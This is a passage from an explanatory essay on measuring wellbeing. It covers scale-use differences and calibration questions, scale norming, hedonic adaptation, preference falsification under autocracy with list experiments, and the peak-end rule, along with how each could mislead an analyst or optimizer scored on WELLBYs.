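5. They use the results to correct averages, variances and correlations for the whole sample. They don't correct individual answers, because even 18 questions give only a rough estimate for one person.

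As an equation, with w for a person's wellbeing on the common scale, the model is

answer = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (w − 60) + error

where 60 is roughly the point around which people's scales differ. Of the 5,970 American online workers who completed the survey in 2022, 3,358 passed the quality checks and made up the main sample. The standard deviation of the shifter was about 8 points out of 100. For 95 per cent of people, the stretcher was between 0.4 and 1.6. Two people at those limits, both at 80 on the common scale and with average shifters, would report 68 and 92.

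A test using height suggests that the correction works. People rated how tall they were from 0 to 100 and separately gave their height in feet and inches. The match between the two, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after the correction.

For life satisfaction, though, the correction made little difference to the estimated links with income, marriage, unemployment and other circumstances. It did change several results for anxiety. People used the scale more similarly around 70, where average life satisfaction lies, than around 55, where the anxiety answers fell. The correction also cut measured inequality in wellbeing by more than half, although about four-fifths of that reduction came from removing random error.

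In The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), two expert evaluators, Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, both rated the paper 95 out of 100. Kaiser, who co-wrote the work on uneven steps, thinks the small change in the life satisfaction results is the most important finding, and good news for the WELLBY if it holds beyond the sample of American online workers. Prati doubts that large surveys have room for many calibration questions, and it is unclear how well the method works with only two or three. Benjamin and colleagues are preparing a revised version with data from a large representative sample.

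Kaiser also describes a trade-off between asking people to rate circles and asking them to rate descriptions of lives. People probably see the same circle, but they may rate circles differently from how they rate their lives. A description of a life is closer to the subject, but people may imagine that life differently, for instance by filling in missing details from their own. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the differences in scale use are general habits that apply to all kinds of questions. The rest are specific to particular subjects, so ratings of circles can't reveal them.

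Comparisons between countries are also unsettled. Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, cites a study of ten European countries in which Denmark fell from first to fifth after a correction based on vignettes. Barrington-Leigh, however, notes that researchers have had limited success in finding cultural differences in how people interpret the question.

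### When the scale changes over time

Fabian calls it scale norming when the points on a person's scale change meaning between surveys. This differs from adaptation, in which people's satisfaction actually recovers after a setback. Scale norming can change the number people report when their satisfaction hasn't changed, or hide a change that did occur.

His main example comes from a study by Stillman and colleagues of Tongans who applied to a visa lottery to move to New Zealand. Two to five years later, the winners had higher real incomes than the losers, but they placed themselves no higher on a ladder from the poorest people to the rich. Yet the winners put their old life in Tonga 0.75 rungs below their present one. They seem to have felt better off and also to have changed what each rung meant to them. Because the ladder was about wealth, the study shows only that the same thing could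 happen with life satisfaction.

In interviews, it can be hard to tell whether a person's life has changed or the standard they judge it by. Fabian describes a man having chemotherapy who was asked whether he was limited in his hobbies. He said "quite a bit", because gardening had become very difficult. Four weeks later he could no longer garden at all and had taken up reading, and he answered "a little". He may have come to enjoy reading just as much, in which case his life had partly recovered. Or he may have started to judge himself by what he could still do.

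Fabian also surveyed 278 master's students and, separately, 1,050 Australians. Participants drew a graph of their life satisfaction over the past ten years. They also rated their lives now and gave the rating they would have given ten years earlier. Of these participants, 157 (11.8 per cent) drew a substantial change but gave two ratings no more than one point apart. Fabian considers scale norming widespread, but accepts that many of these answers were reasonable, because a graph leaves more room for change than a scale from 1 to 10. Participants gave all their answers in one sitting, so Fabian didn't observe anyone's scale changing over the decade.

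The main alternative to a change in how people use the scale is faulty memory. In a German survey, people's recollections of how satisfied they had been a year earlier correlated at only 0.5 with what they had said at the time. Fabian thinks people may be rating the past on a new scale, but he reads Prati and Claudia Senik as attributing such mismatches to errors of memory. Much of the gap may need neither explanation, since Fabian notes that answers to life satisfaction questions correlate at only 0.5 to 0.7 even when people repeat them within two weeks. According to Kaiser and Lepinteur, Prati and Senik have since worked on correcting for differences in scale use.

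Expectations can distort memory too. In an experiment by Ross, students took a study skills course that had no effect. Students who rated their skills at 6 afterwards remembered starting at 4, apparently because they assumed the course had helped.

### Moving the scale on purpose

A change of scale can hide a decline. A simple version of the model is

report = shift + stretch × wellbeing

Suppose a woman's wellbeing is 6, with a shift of 0 and a stretch of 1, so she reports 6. Over the next year her wellbeing falls to 5 while her shift rises to 1.5. She now reports 1.5 + 1 × 5 = 6.5. At £13,000 per WELLBY, an analyst would record a gain of £6,500, although she has lost wellbeing worth £13,000. Any shift above 1 would have made the loss look like a gain. For comparison, Benjamin and colleagues found that natural differences between people have a standard deviation of about 0.8 on this scale.

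Somebody could try to cause such a shift. A survey office might begin with a practice question in which an ordinary life scores 8. A wellbeing app could ask users to rate each day and tell anyone who enters 6 that most people would call it an 8. A government might change how schools give marks, since Benjamin and colleagues cite a study that found a correlation between countries' pass marks and their average wellbeing scores. But the correlation doesn't show that marking systems affect the scores, and a new system would take a generation to have much effect.

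A randomised trial of the app would count the shift as a benefit, because only the people who used it would have learned the new scale. Calibration questions might reveal the trick, depending on what people had learned:

| What happened | Ratings of circles | Ratings of other people's lives | Ratings of one's own life |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learned to give higher numbers to everything | Rise | Rise | Rise |
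| People learned to call any decent life an 8 | No change | Rise | Rise |
| People learned to call their own life an 8 | No change | No change | Rise |
| People's lives improved | No change | No change | Rise |

Even the change in the top row is easy to miss. The method sets the average shifter to zero, so if analysts calibrated each year's survey separately, a shift that affected everyone equally would not appear in the results. To detect it, they would have to keep the first year's scale as the standard and check whether the same circle was getting higher ratings.

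Calibration cannot distinguish between the last two rows, but asking people to rate the past might. If the woman in the example rated last year's life on this year's scale, she would give it 1.5 + 6 = 7.5, a point above her present 6.5, and the decline would be visible. But this works only if she remembers last year accurately. If the app had also been telling her that her life was getting better, she might remember last year as worse than it was, like the students who took the useless course.

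## Do scores return to their old level after lives change?

People's feelings and life satisfaction often drift back towards their earlier level after a wedding, a bereavement or a pay rise. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation. If people always adapted completely, no improvement in their lives could raise their life satisfaction scores for long.

For decades many psychologists believed roughly that. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, trace the idea to research on perception, where someone used to lifting heavy objects finds a moderate one light. In 1971, Brickman and Campbell applied this to happiness. In a simplified form, their theory is

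satisfaction = usual level + (circumstances − what the person is used to)

Suppose that what people are used to moves halfway toward their actual circumstances each year. An improvement that raises someone's score by one point in the first year then leaves it 0.5 points above its old level in the second year and 0.25 in the third. For the score to stay one point higher, their circumstances would have to improve enough to add another half a point every year, which is why Brickman and Campbell wrote of a "hedonic treadmill". They thought everyone returned to a neutral level. According to the later set-point theory, each person returns to their own level, which is usually above neutral and depends mainly on their genes and personality.

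### Lottery winners and accident victims

The most famous evidence for the treadmill is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 non-winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners' average happiness was 4.0, the non-winners' 3.8 and the accident victims' 3.0. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday events than the non-winners did.

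Diener's influential 1984 review reported that paralysed people were no less happy than anyone else, but the study's figures show they were less happy. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026) lists further problems, including modest winnings and a single round of interviews, which can't show whether anybody's happiness had changed. The groups also had only 22 people each, so a difference had to be about 0.6 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. The study would probably have missed an effect as large as that of losing a job.

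Later research found that money has lasting effects, at least on life satisfaction. In *The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing* (2020), Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues tracked 18 kinds of event using an annual Australian survey of the same people. People's feelings returned to their earlier level within two years of every kind of good event, but their life satisfaction stayed higher after retirement or a major financial gain, such as a lottery win or an inheritance. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini found a similar split among Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and this effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

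### Following the same people for years

In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) used over 130,000 answers on the 0 to 10 scale from 20 years of a German survey. Like Kaiser and Oswald, they compared each person with themselves over time. The table shows the difference in points for people who stayed married, widowed or unemployed.

| Event | First year | Second year | Third year | After five years or more |
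|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage, men | +0.31 | +0.12 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Marriage, women | +0.39 | +0.18 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Death of spouse, men | −1.02 | −0.21 | −0.27 | +0.31 |
| Death of spouse, women | −1.02 | −0.32 | 0.00 | +0.32 |
| Unemployment, men | −0.76 | −0.78 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| Unemployment, women | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.15 |

Unemployment is the clear exception to the hedonic treadmill, at least for men, though the figures for five years or more rest on only 70 answers from men and 33 from women. The harm seems to come from having no job rather than from having lost one. When Clark and colleagues controlled for current employment, the effect of a layoff disappeared within two years. According to Replication Index, satisfaction recovers when people find work, and early evidence of lasting harm from past unemployment did not hold up in better-controlled studies.

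How complete a recovery looks depends on which earlier years count as the old level. Clark and colleagues compared the years after an event with all the earlier ones, including those just before it, when many people's satisfaction had already changed. Men's satisfaction was already 0.32 points higher in the year before their wedding, and women's was 0.53 points lower in the year before their husband died. Including those years makes the later benefit of marriage look smaller and the recovery from widowhood look more complete.

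Many German couples live together for years before they marry. Zimmermann and Easterlin found that single people became more satisfied when they moved in with a partner, and more satisfied again around the wedding. The second rise faded, but they remained as satisfied as when they were living together before marriage, which was more than when they were single. The difference between people with and without a partner is about half a point on the German scale, according to Replication Index. Part of that difference could arise because happier people find partners more easily.

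Estimates of recovery from widowhood vary more. Most of the effect was gone after two years in both the German and the Australian data, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* reports a review by Lucas in which recovery took about seven years. *Population- and Individual-Level Changes in Life Satisfaction Surrounding Major Life Stressors*, another analysis of German data, reports that average satisfaction recovered only partly from divorce, widowhood and unemployment, and that people varied widely around the average.

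Satisfaction recovers least after disability. Lucas followed people in Germany and Britain before and after they became disabled and found moderate to large falls in satisfaction, with little improvement over the following years. Many were older people whose health was still getting worse, so the result is weaker evidence about a young person who loses a leg and then has good rehabilitation. Kettlewell and colleagues also found no adaptation to serious injury or illness, separation or major financial loss.

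### A better house, and a gain that fades

A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence that satisfaction can fade after a real improvement. TECHO, a Latin American charity, builds basic houses for families who live in shacks of cardboard, tin and plastic. It had more eligible families than houses, so it chose recipients by lottery. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, studied 2,373 of the eligible households in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay.

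About 16 months after construction, families whom TECHO had offered a house were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to be satisfied with their quality of life than families not offered one. At about 24 months, the difference had fallen to 8 points but was still statistically significant. In the published version of the paper, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) forecast that the gain would disappear after 28 months, but they did not observe this.

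The two figures come from different settlements, which TECHO reached at different times, not from the same families asked twice. The settlements looked similar beforehand, so the comparison is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than the lottery. Families' extra satisfaction with their floors, walls and roofs also shrank by 41 to 55 per cent. Wear could explain some of that decline, though eight months is a short time for a house to lose half its advantage over a shack.

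People may also stop thinking about a benefit they still have. Nakazato and Schimmack followed Germans for five years after they moved house. The movers remained more satisfied with their housing than before, but their overall life satisfaction barely changed. Replication Index suggests that people stop thinking about a stable home, so they don't consider it when they rate their lives as a whole. If so, life satisfaction scores can stay flat despite a benefit that a question about housing would detect.

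### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin pointed to a similar puzzle for whole countries. Richer people tend to report more happiness than poorer people in the same country, but average happiness did not seem to rise as a country grew richer. One explanation, which *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* sets out, is that people get used to higher incomes and come to want more. Van Praag found evidence of this in 1971. The more people had earned in the past, the more income they needed to call it "good" or "sufficient". Another explanation is that people compare their incomes with their neighbours', and nobody overtakes their neighbours if everyone's pay doubles.

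Economists still dispute whether the Easterlin paradox exists. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that happiness had generally risen with income over time, although not in the United States. Easterlin and his colleagues replied that this confused the short run with the long run. In their view, happiness rises in booms and falls in recessions, but over ten years or more, countries with faster economic growth do not become happier faster.

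More recently, Prati and Senik questioned whether the American trend is really flat. They used old surveys in which Americans rated both their present and past lives to correct for changes in how people use the scale. In the corrected figures, wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. The correction relies on people accurately remembering how their lives used to be, which they often don't. Still, the result makes it hard to treat fifty years of flat scores as proof that economic growth didn't improve people's lives.

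### Why might a score recover?

Imagine a violinist who rates her life 8, loses the use of two fingers and drops to 5. Three years later she answers 8 again. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Her feelings recovered.** She now teaches, and enjoys her days as much as she used to.
- **Her expectations fell.** She no longer hopes to perform, and judges her life by what is still open to her.
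- **She uses the scale differently.** She thinks no better of her life than she did when she answered 5, but she now saves the low numbers for real catastrophes.

Experience sampling would help test the first explanation by showing whether she feels as good from day to day as she did before the injury. A researcher could also ask her to rate her old life again. If she put it above her present life, her use of the scale might have changed, but her expectations might have fallen instead. To tell those two apart, the researcher could ask what she would need to call her life good, and have her rate descriptions of other people's lives. None of these methods works well unless she answered the same questions before the injury.

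Existing studies contain a few clues. In a study by Bogart, people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who had acquired one, and the number of years since the disability began did not explain the difference. If satisfaction recovered as strong feelings wore off, people injured decades ago should have caught up. Replication Index concludes that people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, whereas others have to revise the idea they already had. Kettlewell and colleagues' data on financial gains point the other way. People's feelings fell back after the gains but their life satisfaction didn't, as it should have if their expectations had risen as fast as their wealth.

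### Temporary credit for lasting improvements

Adaptation changes which projects look worthwhile to an optimizer. Suppose two improvements each add one point in the first year. The first keeps its full effect for 20 years, so it produces 20 WELLBYs. At the Treasury's 2021 value of £13,000 per WELLBY, that is worth £260,000 before discounting. The second improvement's effect halves every year, so it produces 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, for a total of about 2 WELLBYs, or £26,000. If the second improvement is a dry house that stands for 20 years, the optimizer gets credit for only about two years of benefit, even though the house shelters the family for all 20.

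The measured gain would then depend as much on the date of the survey as on the house. Judging by the two groups of settlements, a charity that measured its results at 16 months could report two and a half times the gain it would find at 24 months. An optimizer scored on a fixed date would finish its most visible projects shortly before the survey and put off anything whose benefits people soon stop noticing.

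Harms can be undervalued in the same way. Adding up the German figures for widows year by year gives a loss of about 1.1 WELLBYs, or £14,000, over the first five years. The later figures are positive, so the total becomes a gain during the ninth year. This is probably partly because many of the women had low satisfaction before their husbands died, but a system that took the scores literally would count a husband's death as a long-term benefit to his wife.

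### Gains without improvements

Lower expectations could raise people's scores even if nothing were spent on improving their lives. Brickman and Campbell inferred that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", because almost everything afterwards would seem good by comparison.

Rutledge and colleagues tested the role of expectations with a gambling game, first in a laboratory and then with more than 18,000 people on their phones. Players chose between safe and risky options and reported every few rounds how happy they were. Their answers depended less on their total winnings than on whether recent results had beaten their expectations. But good prospects made players happier before they knew the result, so lowering expectations also takes away some happiness. The game measured passing feelings, and the effect on life satisfaction could be different.

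Comparisons are easier to manipulate. When a newspaper put the salaries of University of California staff online, Card and colleagues told a random group of employees about the website and then surveyed everyone. Employees paid less than the median for similar colleagues were less satisfied with their pay and jobs if they had been told about the website. Telling better-paid employees about it did not make them more satisfied. Learning what colleagues earned therefore lowered average satisfaction, though nobody's salary had changed.

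A similar change happened across Norway in 2001, when income records became searchable online by anyone. Perez-Truglia estimates that the gap in life satisfaction between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 21 per cent. Hiding the records again might narrow the gap, although a wider gap doesn't show that average life satisfaction fell.

In California, the lower-paid employees who learned about the website also became more likely to say they would look for a new job. A university that wanted higher satisfaction scores in its staff survey could have tried to keep the salaries secret. Its lower-paid employees would then have been more satisfied but less likely to look for better pay.

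## What do people say when the powerful want to hear that they are happy?

The university employees in Card's study could tell researchers at little risk that they were unhappy with their pay. Where honesty is riskier, people may report a higher number than they believe. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for stating a view one does not hold because of perceived social or political pressure. It changes the number a person reports but not their judgment of their life.

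Most of the research is about support for governments. The evidence on happiness is thinner, and some of it points the other way.

### Why nobody speaks first

Kuran separates a person's private view from their public statement. Most people dislike pretending, and they weigh that dislike against the likely penalty for speaking out. The penalty depends on what others say, because a government can punish one critic more easily than a crowd. But people can see only each other's public statements, so they may not know that many others privately agree with them.

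Suppose ten neighbours privately rate their lives 4 but tell the official survey 8. Two of them would answer honestly if they knew that one other person had. The third would need two others to go first, the fourth would need three, and so on up to the tenth, who would need nine. At first, all ten keep answering 8. If one of the first two loses her fear and says 4 where the others can hear, the other follows, then the third, until all ten have said it. The reported average falls from 8 to 4, although nobody's life has got worse.

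*Lying or Believing?* (Jiang and Yang, 2016) says many scholars think hidden discontent helps to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe lasted so long and then fell so suddenly. Seemingly minor events let people discover how many others were discontented too.

### The list experiment

Political scientists have a way to estimate how many people hold a view without asking any of them to admit it. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a short list of harmless items, and the other sees the same list with the sensitive item added. Everyone says how many items they agree with, but not which ones. Then

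share who hold the sensitive view = average count with the item − average count without it

*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Russia in January 2015, people who saw the names of three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, while people who saw the same three names and Vladimir Putin's supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that about 81 per cent of Russians supported Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86 per cent said they did, so there was little sign that people were lying.

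This protection makes the estimate less precise. The margin of error on the direct figure was under 2 percentage points, while the list figure could have been anywhere from 70 to 91 per cent. The method also doesn't hide the views of anyone who agrees with every item or with none, so researchers try to choose the harmless items so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them.

### China and Russia

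Two online surveys in China in 2020, each of about 2,000 people, used both direct questions and lists. When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party's leadership. Support estimated from the lists was between 50 and 70 per cent, depending on the statement. Few people said directly that they didn't protest because they feared the consequences, but the estimate from the lists was nearly 40 per cent.

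Other list experiments in China have found smaller gaps. In *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) found that people overstated their support by 16 to 22 percentage points on four common questions. *Making the List*, by Nicholson and Huang, reports consistent overstatement of 5 to 14 points.

Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, compared two large face-to-face surveys, one with a direct question about trust in county officials and the other with a list. The direct question put trust at 37.8 per cent and the list at 23.4. People with health insurance or a pension from the state's expanding welfare programmes expressed more trust than others when interviewers asked directly, but this link disappeared in the list data. The surveys were a year apart, so the comparison is imperfect. But if a programme makes people feel that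 they ought to sound grateful, an analyst who evaluates it by survey may count the gratitude as a benefit.

The later Russian results show why a gap between the two methods doesn't prove that people lied. Frye and colleagues used the same kind of list for the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro, assuming that Russians have no reason to hide their opinion of him.

| Survey | Putin, asked directly | Putin, in a list | Castro, asked directly | Castro, in a list |
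|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (January for Putin) | 86% | 79–81% | 60% | 51% |
| March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% | 56% | 34% |
| June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 54% | 40% |

In 2021, using a list lowered measured support for Castro about as much as for Putin. People seem to undercount when a list gets longer, which Frye and colleagues call artificial deflation. They cannot say how popular Putin really was in those years, though they think the polls were probably about right. But the lists didn't lower measured support for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Either deflation differs between politicians, or Navalny was more popular than Russians were willing to admit.

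When the researchers used a list of statements instead of names, Castro's support fell from 54 to 23 per cent. The 2020 surveys in China also used statements, and that 31-point drop is as large as most of the gaps they found. Chinese respondents probably do overstate their support, as a different kind of evidence from Shanghai also suggests, but it is very uncertain by how much.

### Why refusals reveal so little

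It is tempting to look for fear in the number of people who answer "don't know". A simple model shows why this can mislead. Let a person's answer be a compromise between their own view and the official one:

answer = (honesty × own view + fear × official view) / (honesty + fear)

where "honesty" is how much they mind pretending. On a question about confidence in the government, let 1 be the most critical answer and 5 the most supportive, with a refusal in the middle at 3, because officials like silence better than criticism but less than praise. A critic whose own view is 1 behaves like this:

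- With no fear, she answers 1.
- When fear matters as much to her as honesty, the result is 3, and she says she doesn't know.
- When fear matters three times as much, the result is 4, and she expresses support.

As people become more afraid, more of them refuse to answer, until silence starts to look disloyal and refusals fall. A free country and a very frightened one could therefore have the same refusal rate.

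People also refuse because they don't understand a question or have no opinion. In the Chinese studies that Li and colleagues review, people with more education and higher incomes were generally less likely to refuse sensitive questions but more likely to give false answers to them. An analyst who used refusal rates to judge honesty would conclude that these people were the most honest.

### Less happy, more loyal

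On 25 September 2006, Chinese television announced that the Communist Party had dismissed Chen Liangyu, its popular leader in Shanghai, and was investigating him for corruption. Foreign media mostly described a power struggle. Interviewers for a national survey that happened to be under way spoke to 119 people in Shanghai before the announcement and 281 afterwards. Jiang and Yang compared the change in answers in Shanghai with the change in other provinces.

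After the announcement, people in Shanghai agreed more with statements such as "Following the government can never be wrong". Their answers to the three political statements moved towards the government by 14 to 32 per cent of a standard deviation. But their ratings of how happy their lives were, from "very unhappy" to "very happy", fell by 51 per cent of a standard deviation. There was no similar fall at the same time of year in 2005.

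Two details suggest that fear was behind the political answers. People professed more support to older interviewers, who were easier to mistake for officials than students were. The gap between professed support and the less political answers also grew most among people who were rich, educated, often online or employed by the state. These people tended to be well informed and to have a lot to lose.

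So in the best-documented case, people under pressure to sound loyal did not also try to sound happy. Jiang and Yang had expected the happiness question to be safer. They later asked one group of Chinese internet users for their real answers and another for the answers most people would give. The two groups' answers differed on the political statements but not on happiness. (They also note that nobody in Shanghai refused the happiness question, though refusals are weak evidence either way.)

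*The autocratic trust bias* (Tannenberg, 2017) compared survey respondents in Africa who thought the government had sent the interviewer with those who thought the survey was independent. In more autocratic countries, the two groups' answers about the state differed substantially. Tannenberg found no difference on innocuous, apolitical questions in any kind of country.

Under most governments, people probably see a question about their own lives as apolitical. That might change if the government made the answers a national target and judged local officials by them. The Shanghai happiness question could reveal discontent partly because nobody had an obvious reason to fake the answer. Many people already live where they might have such a reason. Afrobarometer's *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa as supply wanes* (2026) found only 13 of 38 African countries where most people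 feel completely free to say what they think.

National averages can't show whether fear already inflates happiness scores. *The Relationship between Democracy and Subjective Well-Being* notes that earlier research found no significant link between how democratic a country is and how satisfied its people say they are. That could be because people in autocracies exaggerate their satisfaction, or because democracy affects satisfaction less than other things do.

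Autocrats have reason to want happy citizens. Zhang, Howley and Hetschko (2025), in *Happy citizens trust their rulers*, used surveys that followed the same people in China over time and found that a rise in wellbeing increased political trust. They also found that people with low trust were more likely to act in ways that undermine the regime.

### Putting on a brave face

People may exaggerate their happiness even when nobody threatens them, to be pleasant to an interviewer or to avoid sounding as if they need help. Interviewers do affect answers on other subjects. Adida, Ferree and colleagues found that people in 14 African countries answered differently depending on whether the interviewer shared their ethnicity, and that the effect was larger for some kinds of question than for others.

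For happiness, the evidence is suggestive at best. People report slightly more happiness in personal interviews than on questionnaires, but those who agree to an interview may already be happier and more sociable. Reported happiness can also differ from behaviour. In the US, political conservatives report more happiness than liberals do, yet *If you're happy, do you show it?* found that liberals used more positive language and smiled more intensely and genuinely in photographs. Conservatives might be overstating their happiness, or smiles might be a poor measure of it.

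In *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024) asked people more directly how honest they would be. People in a relationship imagined that it ended within a week and rated from 1 to 7 how happy they would feel on a typical day two months later. They also gave the number they would report on a survey at that time. Other participants answered similar questions about the death of a loved one, a promotion or a dream job.

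On average, people expected to overstate their happiness by 0.57 points after a break-up and by 0.49 after a death. For the two good events, the average gap between reported and felt happiness was close to zero. Nearly half of the people who imagined a break-up expected to report more happiness than they felt, while 13 per cent expected to report less. Among people who had been through a break-up in the past six months, the average gap was similar, at 0.61. The sample of recently bereaved people was too small to give a clear result.

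Asking for both numbers might have encouraged people to invent a difference, so the researchers randomly varied which question came first and compared only the first answers. In that comparison, the expected overstatement was larger, at 0.73 for an imagined break-up and 0.78 for an imagined death.

They also tested whether people can predict their own dishonesty. One group tossed a coin ten times in private and earned 10 cents for each head they reported. They reported an average of 5.59 heads, when honest reports would average 5. A second group, who only imagined taking part, predicted 5.57. The close match shows that people can predict how much they would lie for small amounts of money. Hiding grief is a different kind of lie, and people may be less able to predict how they would do it.

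If the predictions are right, part of what looks like adaptation is pretence. An overstatement of 0.49 points is equivalent to about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. German widows reported a fall of about one point in the first year, so their real loss could have been nearer 1.8. This is a rough inference from Andreoni's figures, since the German survey covers life satisfaction and the 0.49 comes from people imagining how happy they would feel on a typical day. But it shows how an analyst could undervalue preventing a death and still value a promotion roughly correctly.

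### Could a list measure it?

None of this research measures how much fear of punishment raises life-satisfaction scores. The list experiments measure political support, and Andreoni and colleagues measure what people expect to say after bad news.

In principle, list experiments could also measure life satisfaction. The average score on a 0 to 10 scale equals the share of people who answer at least 1, plus the share who answer at least 2, and so on up to 10. (Someone at 4 counts in the first four shares.) Ten experiments, each with a statement such as "I would rate my life at least 6", could therefore recover the average without anyone revealing their score.

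Estimating average life satisfaction from ten list experiments would be expensive and not very accurate. If each list had its own 1,600 respondents and was as precise as the Russian one in January 2015, the average would have a margin of error of about a third of a point. Artificial deflation would also add up across the lists. If each list understated the share by 9 points, as the list about Castro did in 2015, the estimate would be 0.9 too low, and a researcher might conclude that honest people had been exaggerating by almost a point.

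### When nobody is anonymous

An institution can win approval by pleasing people, but a ruler who can identify respondents and punish low answers doesn't need to. In an example using the model of the frightened critic, the official answer is 10, half the population would honestly answer 4, and the other half would honestly answer 8.

| Strength of fear | People at 4 report | People at 8 report | Average |
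|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Equal to honesty | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Five times honesty | 9 | 9.7 | 9.3 |

At the Treasury's £13,000 per WELLBY, the rise from 6 to 9.3 would count as a gain of about £43,000 per person per year. The calculation would leave out any harm from living in fear, because people would be too frightened to report it. The two groups' scores began four points apart and ended less than one point apart, so the survey would also no longer show the ruler clearly who needed help.

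A list experiment would offer little protection from a system that observed everything. If the system had already inferred from someone's purchases and messages that they agreed with exactly two of the harmless items, a count of two would show that they had rejected the sensitive one. People who understood this would falsify their counts too. The system could ignore surveys and judge happiness from faces or private conversations, but if it also punished people for looking miserable, they would have a reason to fake happiness even in private.

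Over time, people may come to believe what they hear everyone else say. In 2020 and 2021, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues truthfully told some Russians that Putin's approval rating was lower than in recent years (*Endogenous Popularity*, 2023). This reduced support for him by 6 to 11 percentage points. Support fell by a similar amount in a list experiment, which suggests that people had changed their minds and not just what they were willing to say. Artificial deflation is less of a problem here because it should affect people equally whether or not they were told about the rating. Telling others that Putin had a strong and stable majority made no significant difference, perhaps because they already thought so.

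A person knows much more about their own life than about a president, so their view of it may be harder to shift. But they still need some idea of what number an ordinary life should get on the scale. If all their neighbours say 9, they might decide that a life like theirs must be a 9. Fear would then have changed their judgment as well as their answer, and making the survey anonymous would not correct it. They might instead believe the neighbours and conclude that everyone else is happier than they are, as the lower-paid employees in California became less satisfied when they learned what their colleagues earned.

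## Can a better ending raise the rating of a worse experience?

People can misjudge their own past even when nobody is pressing them to look happy. To say how a holiday was, someone has to remember it and then judge what they remember, and either step can go wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman therefore distinguished wellbeing as people experience it moment by moment from wellbeing as they remember it. Scientific American's *Colonoscopies Clarify Inner Workings of Minds* quotes his warning: "Confusing experience with the memory of it is a compelling cognitive illusion."

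Kahneman proposed measuring lived wellbeing by adding up momentary feelings:

total = (feeling 1 × time it lasted) + (feeling 2 × time it lasted) + …

This requires more than equal steps between the numbers. Zero has to mean neutral, and one minute at 4 has to be exactly as bad as two minutes at 2. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) also set out a weaker principle, temporal monotonicity, which avoids most of these requirements. Under this principle, adding painful moments to an experience can only make it worse overall, and adding pleasant ones can only make it better. People's ratings of their own experiences often violate this principle, even though it seems obvious.

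### Peaks, ends and lengths

The peak-end rule is the tendency to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end. Duration neglect is the tendency to give little weight to how long the experience lasted. In its simplest form, the rule is

remembered pain = (worst moment + final moment) / 2

Suppose a patient rates her pain 2, 4 and 8 in successive minutes of a procedure, and the doctor then stops. The table compares this procedure with two others in which the doctor continues for another two minutes.

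| Pain in each minute | Total | Peak-end average | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8 | 14 | 8 | 4.7 |
| 2, 4, 8, 5, 2 | 21 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 2, 4, 8, 6, 5 | 25 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Adding two minutes of pain rated 5 and 2 raises the total by half but lowers the peak-end average from 8 to 5. The simple average also falls, because it too ignores length. So even a patient who remembered her average pain perfectly might prefer the procedure with more total pain. If the extra minutes are rated 6 and 5 instead, the peak-end average still falls but the simple average rises.

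### Cold water and colonoscopies

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would choose more pain. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. The researchers varied the order and the hand. They then told the students to expect a third trial and let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

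Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the longer trial. Discomfort, measured on a scale from 0 to 14, was almost the same in both trials at 60 seconds, and fell by an average of 2.7 points during the longer trial's extra half-minute. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, who had felt little or no relief, 5 chose it. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the discomfort meter, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

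Many of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but their choice correlated only weakly with this knowledge (0.16) and strongly with their memory of which trial was more uncomfortable (0.80). One student muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. Kahneman and colleagues call the preference a mistake. They doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if the experimenter had offered a dry towel after 60 seconds.

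Fredrickson and Kahneman found the same neglect of length with short, plotless films, which ranged from penguins at play to an amputation. Each film came in two versions, one three times as long as the other. Viewers rated their feelings continuously as they watched and gave an overall rating afterward. Their ratings at the most intense moment and at the end predicted the overall rating well, and the film's length did not improve the prediction.

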